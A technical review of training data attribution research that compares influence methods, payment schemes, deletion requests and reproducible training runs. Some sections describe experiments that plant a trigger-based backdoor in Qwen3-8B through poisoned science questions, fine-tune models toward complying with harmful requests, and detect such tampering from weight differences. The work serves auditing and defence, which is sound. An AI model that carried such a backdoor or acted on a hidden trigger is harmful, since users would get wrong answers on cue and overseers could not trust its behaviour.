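Li and colleagues used penalized logistic regression on FashionMNIST to measure mismatch without approximation error. Its objective has only one minimum, so they could calculate most of the quantities almost exactly. They trained on 20,000 images, then ranked 1,000 of them by influence on each of 1,000 test images, varying one choice at a time.

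The study measured three alternatives to the loss. The logit is the model's raw score for the correct class before it converts scores to probabilities. The hard margin is that logit minus the highest logit of any other class. The soft margin is a smoother version of the hard margin that always rises when the loss falls.

| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
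|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 87% |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 70% |
| Change | Removal and adding 0.00001 to the weight | 0.980 | 99% |
| Change | Removal and adding 0.1 to the weight | 0.771 | 89% |
| Training | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 98% |
| Training | One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 52% |

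The last column can be calculated from tau if there are no ties. An unrelated ranking would put 50 per cent of pairs in the same order.

Removal and reweighting rank examples differently, but how differently depends on how much weight is added. If the training loss is the usual average over 20,000 images, each image has a weight of 0.00005. Adding 0.1 to that weight is like putting 2,000 more copies of the image into the data. Adding 0.0001 is like putting in two more copies, and the resulting ranking has a tau of 0.964 with the removal ranking. Adding 0.00001 raises the weight by a fifth, and the ranking is almost the same as for removal. This fits the earlier regression result that, with plenty of data, choosing between removal and a small reweighting usually makes little difference.

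The difference between one step and the inverse Hessian is much larger. Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and damping of 0.01, which by the earlier rule corresponds to about 1,000 steps of further training. So the two training rows roughly compare one step with five steps, and one step with 1,000. Over a long run, an example's effect levels off in steep directions and keeps growing in shallow ones, so different examples rank highest.

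All of these calculations start from the finished model, so the disagreement can't come from the starting point. In a strictly convex model, sensitivity equals contribution once further training has converged, but ranking the examples by sensitivity after one step can still give a completely different order.

The two rankings agree more at the top. They share 38 per cent of their highest-scoring twentieth, whereas unrelated rankings would share about 5 per cent. Someone who reads only the top few examples could therefore greatly overestimate how well the methods agree overall.

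Li and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The training rows were similar, with a tau of 0.970 for five steps and 0.058 for the inverse Hessian. But removal and reweighting were now almost uncorrelated, with values of −0.052 and 0.060 for the two weight changes they reported.

They consider this the same general pattern, but there may be another explanation. After they reversed the sign for removal, the two scores had the same sign for only 5 to 11 per cent of the images, when guessing would give about half. If the network had not reached a minimum, extra training would move the test loss in the same direction whether an image was removed or given more weight. Reversing one sign would then make the signs disagree for nearly all the images. Small differences in how far each run progressed could also scramble the ranking. The result may come from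 the non-convergence gap, so it is weak evidence that removal and reweighting differ this much in neural networks.

The tests of approximation error kept the specification fixed. When the behaviour was the loss or the hard margin, first-order estimates of a single step became less accurate as the step grew. They stayed accurate for the logit, which is a linear function of the parameters in this model. Inverse-Hessian estimates also became less accurate as the added weight increased.

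### Changing the measured behaviour

Li and colleagues tested the choice of behaviour in neural networks by looking for wrong labels. They trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20 per cent of them mislabelled, and kept 5,000 correctly labelled images as a trusted set. They ranked the training images by how much each seemed to harm the model's behaviour on the trusted set.

The table shows AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the wrong labels are near the top of the ranking. A random ranking scored 0.198.

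| Method | Loss | Logit of the correct class | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| LiSSA | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

LiSSA beat TracIn by a wide margin when the behaviour was the loss. Changing the behaviour to the logit made TracIn much better and LiSSA worse, so TracIn won. A benchmark that measured only the loss would have suggested that LiSSA is the better method in general.

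The change may be partly due to how each behaviour weights the trusted images. The loss barely changes on an image that the model already classifies confidently, so these images have little effect on the score. The logit gives them as much weight as the difficult ones. This doesn't explain why LiSSA got worse.

Li and colleagues had no retraining results for individual images to compare the scores with, so their findings don't show that the logit made TracIn more accurate. The best behaviour to measure depended on the estimator, but if one behaviour were simply the right one, every accurate estimator should do best with it. Someone who doesn't already know which labels are wrong has no obvious way to choose a behaviour. Li and colleagues recommend trying several and checking the results by changing the data and retraining.

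They did this by removing the most harmful 10 per cent of images in each ranking. For TracIn, accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points when the ranking used the logit and by 1.1 when it used the loss. The retraining results were noisy, though. Removing a random 1 per cent of the images lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, while removing a random 10 per cent lowered it by only 1.7.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the measured behaviour should match the question being asked. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, of which 500 had a wrong final answer and another 500 had an explanation that belonged to a different question. Scores based on the model's answer, measured by its logit or its margin over the other choices, identified the wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94. Scores based on the explanation loss reached only 0.11 to 0.13,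 about the same as guessing. For mismatched explanations, the explanation loss worked better. Gradient similarity had an AUPRC of 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. The same reversal occurred in two other language models.

Sindlinger and colleagues report that Kowal and colleagues (2026) found something similar. Scores based on the loss picked out examples of generic concepts in the test text, and measuring the concept of interest found the relevant examples more directly. Sindlinger and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing pairs of sentences that differ only in the property they were studying. They subtracted a training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one, which should cancel the effect of everything the two versions share.

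### Deleting, reweighting or rewriting

The second choice includes editing an example as well as changing its weight. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared all three kinds of change on the same examples. They fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 instructions and responses, and studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

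They used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by their influence on the probability of abstaining responses to 300 such questions. They took the 1,600 examples at each end of the ranking, or 2.5 per cent of the data, and called them helpful and harmful. They deleted each group, doubled its weight, or kept its instructions and replaced the responses with ones that either declined to answer or agreed to comply. After each change, they retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order, so the experiment measured contribution.

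Deletion and reweighting had small, inconsistent effects, often no better than those of changing random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting worked much better. In the 7-billion-parameter model, rewriting the helpful examples raised the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained from 47 per cent to 60 per cent, and rewriting the harmful ones raised it to 63 per cent. Rewriting random examples raised it to 50 per cent.

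They repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, the unchanged model scored 0.841, where higher is safer.

| Change | Helpful examples | Harmful examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

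According to the influence scores, doubling the weight of the helpful examples should have made the model safer, and doubling the weight of the harmful ones should have made it less safe. The opposite happened, although the differences were small. Rewriting the helpful examples as compliance cut the score in half.

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can find good places to intervene even when reweighting those examples achieves little. This is reasonable, but the success of rewriting doesn't show that the scores were accurate. Replacing a response amounts to deleting one example and adding another with the same instruction. If deletion does almost nothing, most of the effect must come from the new response, which wasn't used to compute the original score. The scores helped to choose instructions where a new response would have a large effect, but they didn't reliably predict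 the original examples' contribution, which is what would change without them.

### Groups of examples

These experiments changed 1,600 examples at once, and researchers usually score a group by adding up its members' scores. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out that this sum is valid for a first-order estimate but not for the true effect of removing the group. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes an earlier framework by Zhang and colleagues in which the unit receiving credit is one of three parts.

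Additive scores give two near-duplicates full credit each, even if adding both helps little more than adding one. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* notes that such scores reduce the search for the most influential group to picking the highest-scoring examples. That group may be full of near-duplicates.

Heo and colleagues add a second-order term. If δ is the estimated change in the parameters after removing the group, and H_g is the Hessian of the evaluation function, the effect is approximately

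∇gᵀδ + ½δᵀH_gδ

The first part is the usual sum. Since δ is a sum over the group's members, the second part contains a term for every pair of members. If g curves upward, a pair's term is positive when the two examples move the output in similar ways.

They tested this on six tasks by removing groups of similar examples and retraining from scratch. The extra term improved the rank correlation with retraining on every task, by up to 0.67. They also used it to choose 13,534 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Models trained on the examples with the highest ordinary influence scores solved 19 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained on random examples solved 47 per cent, and those trained on examples chosen with the extra term solved 53 per cent.

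The correction accounts only for curvature in the evaluation function. In the two-example model, the prediction for the test point is u, so H_g is zero and the extra term vanishes. If the data contained two copies of example A, the formula would still not capture that removing one copy leaves the prediction unchanged while removing both lowers it by 1.

A group's total can also hide members with opposite effects. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) divided each group into two clusters of examples with similar gradients. In one random group of MNIST digits, the two clusters had opposite effects on several classes, which partly cancelled in the sum. Multiplying the sum by one fitted factor improved the predictions, and giving each cluster its own factor improved them further. On a logistic regression task with 30 per cent of the data removed, R², which is 1 for perfect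 predictions, was 0.891 with one factor and 0.945 with two. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent removed, it was 0.965 with one factor and 0.975 with two.

Even the ordinary sum ranked these groups accurately, whereas on Heo and colleagues' hardest tasks it had almost no correlation with the true effect. But Choi and colleagues compared their estimates with the PBRF, which the influence function approximates by design. They also used random groups, and damping of 0.1 and 0.3 for the neural networks, which makes agreement with the PBRF easier. An ordinary sum of influence scores can therefore rank groups well by their effect under the PBRF but badly by their contribution.

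### Is it still useful to separate contribution from sensitivity?

Li and colleagues' framework involves three choices, and contribution and sensitivity are two settings of one of them. That choice includes the starting point, the length of training, the optimizer and the random seed. On FashionMNIST, the length of training mattered more than any other choice they varied.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* considers systems whose behaviour affects the data they learn from next, such as a recommendation system that learns from clicks on its own suggestions. Without one of those clicks, the system might have made different suggestions and collected different clicks. The investigator has to decide whether the counterfactual run uses the data actually collected or the data the altered system would have collected.

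Li and colleagues' controlled experiments don't test how much the starting point matters in a neural network. The starting point makes no difference in the convex model, and they started every counterfactual run in the CIFAR-10 check from the finished model. The evidence that contribution and sensitivity differ in real networks still comes mainly from Bae and colleagues and from Wei and colleagues.

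The three choices also interact. Suppose we change example A's label from 2 to 4 instead of deleting it. Retraining from (0, 0) ends at (2, 2), and so does further training from (1, 1). The prediction rises from 1 to 2 in both cases, so the two questions have the same answer. The answers differ for deletion because deletion also removes the curvature that example A provided. The starting point may matter much less for an edit that leaves the curvature in place.

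The distinction remains useful because the starting point determines what an investigator needs. With the finished model and its data, an investigator can delete, reweight or rewrite any example and then train the model further. These are not enough to find out how the model would have turned out if its developer had made the same change at the beginning of training.

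## What each answer lets an auditor conclude, 2024 to 2026

Auditors usually want to find the data behind a bad behaviour, repair the model, pay the owners of the data, or honour a request to delete some of it. All of these except repair concern the original training run, so they call for an answer about contribution. The right question for a repair depends on whether the developer will retrain from scratch or continue from the finished model.

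### Finding the data behind a bad behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Li and colleagues planted one in Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning it on 5,000 science questions. In 500 poisoned examples, the question had the heading "Review Set", ended with a note that a "calibration protocol" was active, and came with a wrong answer. Another 500 had the same note but the heading "Practice Set" and the right answer, so the model had to learn the combination of heading and note. The other 4,000 had no note.

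After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9 per cent of new questions that had both the heading and the note. It still answered about 94 per cent of ordinary questions correctly.

Li and colleagues then ranked the training examples by their estimated influence on the wrong answer. Using the logit of that answer, TracIn had an AUPRC of 0.872, compared with 0.105 for a random ranking. TracIn needs checkpoints from the training run. Gradient similarity, which an auditor can calculate from the finished model alone, reached only 0.221 with the same logit.

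A high AUPRC shows that the poisoned examples ranked highly, but not that they caused the backdoor. To test whether they did, Li and colleagues removed the top 500 examples in each ranking and fine-tuned the model again with the same seed and settings. Because this is retraining, it measures contribution, but only to fine-tuning, since both runs started from a model that already had its general abilities.

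| How they chose the 500 examples | Share of the poison removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| Gradient similarity, answer logit | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| TracIn, loss on the whole response | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, margin over other answers | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| All the poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |

Removing the examples TracIn selected worked almost as well as removing all the poisoned examples, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. As a control, Li and colleagues removed the 500 examples that contained the note but had the right answer. Attack success stayed at 81.1 per cent, so those examples were not responsible for the attack.

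The table also shows how redundant the poison was. Removing more than a fifth of it made almost no difference. Removing the examples chosen by margin left a quarter of it, which was too little to create the backdoor. The middle row averages three very different results, which suggests that half the poison was close to the minimum needed. The contribution of any one poisoned example was therefore probably close to zero. An auditor who tested them one at a time by leave-one-out retraining could clear all 500, even though together they created the backdoor.

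Sensitivity can mislead this auditor in a different way, by ranking examples the model still gets wrong above poisoned ones it has already fitted. This may partly explain why gradient similarity did so badly here, although gradient similarity is also only a one-step estimate.

The experiment was easier than most real investigations because Li and colleagues knew the trigger. When they measured influence on questions without the note, or on the right answer instead of the planted one, no gradient method had an AUPRC above 0.309. An auditor who has seen the bad behaviour can use it as the test case, but one who only suspects a backdoor has no suitable test case. TracIn also worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B, where its AUPRC was 0.464. That model learned a weaker backdoor, with an attack success rate of 49 per cent.

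### Repairing the model

A developer who has found the poisoned examples can fine-tune again without them, as Li and colleagues did, and contribution predicts the result. The developer can also continue training the finished model on cleaned data, in which case the result depends on sensitivity. Continued training usually takes less computation and is the only option for someone who has downloaded the model.

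The two repairs can have different results. In the two-example model, retraining without example A lowers the prediction from 1 to 0, but leaving it out of further training changes nothing. To change the prediction through further training, the developer has to add data that contradicts what the model learned. If the developer changes example A's label from 2 to 0 and continues training, the parameters move from (1, 1) to (0, 0) and the prediction falls to 0.

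The same may be true of the backdoor. Further training on clean questions without the note may do little to change the model's answers to questions that have it. Training on questions with both the "Review Set" heading and the note, paired with the right answers, would target the backdoor directly. Li and colleagues did not test further training, so their result doesn't show that removing the poison would repair the existing model.

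Retraining a model from scratch can fail to repair it if the developer uses sensitivity to choose which examples to remove. In the finished two-example model, both examples have a sensitivity of 0, so the developer can't use it to choose between them and might remove example B, which would change nothing.

Repairing a model by further training requires the finished model and suitable data, which need not come from the original training set. Retraining from scratch requires the training algorithm and the original data. In either case, the developer can test the repaired model directly, so a mistake in the attribution scores is easier to discover here than in the other three tasks.

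### Paying data owners

At least one organisation already links payments to attribution. STIM, the Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, offers a licence for AI companies that train on its members' music. According to CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, the use of a neutral attribution provider is mandatory. The launch in September 2025 involved two startups and a deliberately small part of STIM's repertoire. One of the startups, Songfox, helps people make covers and AI-generated songs. Euronews (2025) reported that companies would pay licensing fees and a share of revenue, with some money going to artists upfront.

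STIM shares the payment for training equally among all the works in the licence, which requires knowing only which works the licence covers. For music that the model generates, it wants to pay according to which works influenced each output. Where attribution isn't reliable enough, STIM will base the payment on how the service used the works in its training data. STIM describes attribution as "relatively new and untested", and at first requires monthly analyses so that it can evaluate the technology. In Canada, the rights society SOCAN has begun a similar project with the company Musical AI. According to Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026), tracking will come first and payment later.

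STIM's public explanation refers to "actual influence" without specifying a counterfactual. An owner who wants a share of the income because the music helped to make the product is asking about contribution. Sensitivity would be a strange basis for payment, because the owner would receive less the more the model learned from the music, and a company could reduce its royalties by training for longer. In the two-example model, the sensitivity to example A over one further step falls from 0.2 at the start of training to about 0.02 after ten steps.

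Paying creators also requires more precise scores than finding bad data does. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) reports that two attribution methods can rank creators in similar orders while their scores differ by orders of magnitude. A ranking is enough to decide which examples to inspect first, but if royalties are proportional to the scores, the choice of method could change a creator's pay a hundredfold. The paper proposes combining a fixed licence fee with royalties, and derives a rule for balancing them when the scores are noisy. It concludes that musicians with very recognisable styles would gain from royalties, but that attribution for audio is still too noisy to track their contribution.

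### Duplicates and the Shapley value

Leave-one-out contribution has a more basic problem as a rule for payment. Suppose two people each own a copy of example A, and the training data contains both copies and example B. Removing either copy alone would not change the result, because the other copy would remain. Each copy's contribution is therefore 0, and neither owner would be paid, even though their data produced the entire result.

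The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this by considering every subset of the data. Let U(S) be the usefulness of a model trained only on the subset S, and let n be the number of examples. The Shapley value of example i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over all subsets S that leave out example i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with the same size as S. Put another way, we add the examples one at a time in a random order, retrain after each addition, and record how much the result changes when we add example i. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders.

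If usefulness is the prediction for the test point after training from (0, 0), the first copy of example A to arrive raises the prediction from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each copy arrives before the other in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Example B never changes the prediction, so its value is 0. The values add up to the full prediction of 1.

The Shapley value is the only rule with these four properties:

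- An example that never changes the result gets nothing.
- Examples with the same effect get the same amount.
- The values add up to the total usefulness.
- If the total is a sum of several measures of usefulness, an example's value is the sum of its values for each.

These properties suit payment well, but they don't determine who counts as one participant. If one owner supplied two copies of example A and another supplied one, each copy would get a third of the payment, so the first owner would receive twice as much for the same information. If we treat each owner's data as a single participant, each owner gets half. *What's a Credit Worth?* scores whole catalogues instead of songs because a catalogue already groups the data by the person to pay.

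Calculating exact Shapley values requires training a model on every subset of the examples. With 20 examples, this takes more than a million training runs, and each additional example doubles the number. Researchers can sample subsets instead, but they still have to retrain many times. The values are also averages over many training runs, but the owners may want a share of the income from one particular model.

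*Data Shapley in One Training Run* offers a way to calculate similar values while training a single model. Instead of asking how a subset would have performed over a whole run, it considers one step at a time. It calculates how much the test loss would have fallen if that step had used only some of the examples in its batch, finds the Shapley values for that step, and adds up the results over all the steps. If the learning rate is η and H is the Hessian of the test loss, the value of example i at one step is approximately

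η∇L(z)ᵀ∇Lᵢ − (η²/2)∇LᵢᵀHΣⱼ∇Lⱼ

where j runs over the batch. The first term is the step-by-step TracIn score. The second takes away part of the credit for progress that other examples in the batch would have made too, and shares that reduction equally within each pair.

The paper also shows how to calculate these products during ordinary training without storing a separate gradient for each example. The version with only the first term takes barely longer than training alone. The researchers tested it on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. When they removed the examples with negative values, about 16 per cent of the data, a new model reached the same test loss in about 25 per cent fewer steps.

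For payments, the main weakness is that the method never considers training on a smaller dataset from the start. Suppose training uses one copy of example A in one step and a second copy in the next. The prediction rises by 0.2 and then by 0.16, so the copies are credited with those amounts. But if either copy were missing, the other would raise the prediction by 0.2, so each copy's ordinary Shapley value is the average of 0.2 and 0.16, or 0.18. The total is 0.36 either way, but under this method the owner of the copy used first is paid more. The second term doesn't correct this, because it compares only examples in the same batch. This can happen even when the values for individual steps are very accurate.

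The developer has to choose the test cases before training starts, or save checkpoints and accept a rougher estimate. For music royalties, the test cases would be songs that customers haven't generated yet. The calculation was also designed for plain stochastic gradient descent, which the paper uses as a stand-in for Adam, the optimizer developers usually use to train language models.

One of its experiments has attracted interest because of its implications for copyright. The researchers asked GPT-4 to rewrite training documents and measured how highly each original ranked when the rewrite was the test case. When the rewrite shared only the topic with the original, the original ranked about 142nd on average, compared with about 20,900th in a search based on shared words. They argue that some owners should therefore receive royalties even when the output doesn't resemble their work. The result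 shows that the scores reflect more than copied wording. But it doesn't show that the model would have written anything different without the document, since it could have learned the same things from many other documents on the topic.

### Honouring a deletion request

If someone asks a developer to remove their record from a model, the most direct way to do so is to produce the model the developer would have had if the record had never been in the data. Contribution involves the same counterfactual, so producing this model generally requires the training algorithm and the remaining data.

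A sensitivity score would give false reassurance. A developer could report that the finished two-example model has a sensitivity of 0 to example A, even though everything the model learned came from A.

A contribution of zero isn't enough either, because it applies to only one output. In the two-example model, the prediction for the input (1, −1) is u − v, which is 0 whether or not training included example A. A developer who tested only that input would find no contribution from example A, even though removing it changes both parameters. Checking more outputs helps, but no list of test cases can cover every question people might ask a large model.

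A developer who deletes one of two copies of an example and retrains has done what was asked, but the new model can still learn everything from the other copy. The developer therefore has to search for copies first, including near-copies, such as a page quoted on another website, which a search for identical text would miss.

Developers who saved checkpoints may not have to retrain from the start. They can restart from the last checkpoint before the run first used the record, leave the record out and repeat the rest. Because the record can't have affected the model before that checkpoint, the result is the same as retraining from the start with every other choice fixed. The later the record first appeared in the run, the more computation this saves.

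### Whether the data was used at all

Contribution and sensitivity both compare what happens with and without an example. Neither establishes whether the example was in the training data, which is a question of membership.

Anyone can calculate a sensitivity score for an example the model has never seen, by comparing further training with and without it. Suppose a new example, C, has input (1, 0) and label 3. The finished two-example model predicts 1 for C, so the gradient for C is (−2, 0), and one training step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises u from 1 to 1.2. The model's sensitivity to C is therefore 0.2, while its sensitivity to A is 0, even though everything the model learned came from A. An auditor who treated a high score as proof of use would wrongly conclude that the developer had trained on C.

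A song or an article can therefore get a high score because the model was trained on it, because the model was trained on similar works, or because training on it would still change the model a lot. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which proposes a faster attribution method for generative models, warns that scores alone do not establish copying or an owner's right to compensation.

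A low score doesn't prove that the developer left an example out. The model may have learned the example completely, or another copy may have made it unnecessary. An example's contribution can be correctly measured as zero even if the example was in every batch.

Measuring contribution doesn't avoid the problem, because an auditor can't remove an example without knowing that it is in the training data. Wei and colleagues assume access to the training data in all three of their settings. An outside auditor often has only the developer's description of the data. If the developer left 500 poisoned examples out of that description, no attribution method could rank them. Retraining on the declared data would produce a different model, but retraining on the actual data with slightly different hardware would too, so the difference wouldn't prove that anything had been left out.

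### A training run that outsiders can replay

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *OPEN-1B* by training a language model so that outsiders can repeat any step and get exactly the same numbers. The model, from the company Gensyn, has 1.6 billion parameters. The release includes the training data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a hash for every step. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file almost certainly changes the hash.

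Open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek come with their parameters but not all their training data. Projects such as OLMo and Pythia also publish the data and the recipe, but anyone who follows the recipe gets slightly different parameters, because computers round after each calculation and the order of additions therefore affects the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 equals 100, because the machine rounds each sum back down to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) equals 101. Different processors add numbers in different orders, and the small differences build up over a long training run.

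Gensyn's software fixes the order of every sum on any hardware and keeps the order of the data the same for any number of machines. An auditor with one ordinary computer can therefore rerun a training step that used 48 GPUs, doing each GPU's share in turn, and compare the hash of the result with the published one. If the developer had added an undisclosed document to that step, the hashes would not match.

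This provides much stronger evidence about membership than any attribution score, but only for the steps that somebody checks. The run had 80,957 steps. If a developer tampered with one of them, an auditor who replayed 1,000 random steps would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of catching it. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many independent auditors share the work until they cover the whole run. They describe the software library that fixes the order of calculations as proprietary, so auditors have to rely on Gensyn's own tools to check its run.

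An auditor who has verified a training run can be certain that a document was in the data but still not know whether the model would have been different without it. Replaying the run exactly makes the document's effect easier to measure, because any difference between the original run and an altered one must come from the alteration.

OPEN-1B's training used no document more than once, so an auditor can measure a document's contribution by restarting from the checkpoint before it appeared. For a document used just after step 80,000, the auditor would rerun the last 957 steps, which would take about 12.5 hours at the original speed on the same 48 GPUs, compared with almost 28 days for the whole run. The auditor would need to replace the document's text, not just ignore its loss, because the model could also see that text while predicting the beginning of the next document.

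Exact reproducibility slows training. On the same 48 GPUs, an optimized version in PyTorch, a standard software library, processed 1,136,000 tokens per second, while the reproducible version processed 217,500, about a fifth as many. Calculating a hash at every step reduced the reproducible version's speed to 169,400 tokens per second. Partly because of this slowdown, Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B on 400 billion tokens, a tenth as many as the comparable OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B's average benchmark score was 25.4, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

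### When the auditor has only the weights

An auditor who downloads a fine-tuned model often has none of the fine-tuning data, so they can't measure even the model's sensitivity to that data. But they may have the base model, and can subtract its parameters from the fine-tuned model's to see what fine-tuning changed.

In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used these differences to detect harmful fine-tuning. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the responses it should give. They first fine-tuned copies of a base model on three kinds of data: examples of complying with harmful requests, examples of refusing them, and ordinary tasks. They used the average parameter change for each kind as a reference.

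The TRACE method then approximates the change in an unknown model as a mixture of the harmful reference and a combination of the other two. The score is the harmful reference's share of the mixture. For example, if the weights on the harmful and harmless references are 0.3 and 0.7, the score is 0.3. The auditor doesn't need to run the unknown model or know what data it was fine-tuned on.

In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between this score and the true share of harmful examples ranged from 0.986 to 0.992. To check that the score didn't just reflect exposure to harmful requests, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of models on the same requests, training one to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE separated the two groups with an average AUC of 0.988. Even when only 5 per cent of the examples were harmful, it distinguished harmful from ordinary fine-tuning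 almost perfectly.

TRACE did badly on backdoored models when it had no reference for that kind of training. Its AUC was 0.232, where guessing would give 0.5, so models with the backdoor tended to get lower scores than those without it. Adding a reference made from backdoored models raised the AUC to 0.721. An auditor therefore has to suspect a particular kind of tampering and be able to make examples of it from the same base model.

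Even a perfect score would not identify which examples the developer used, because different examples of the same kind leave such similar traces. Bao and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 50 to 200 while keeping the harmful share the same, and the score barely moved. When they made the references from one collection of harmful examples and tested them on models trained on another, TRACE still separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning, which makes it useful to auditors who can't see the data.
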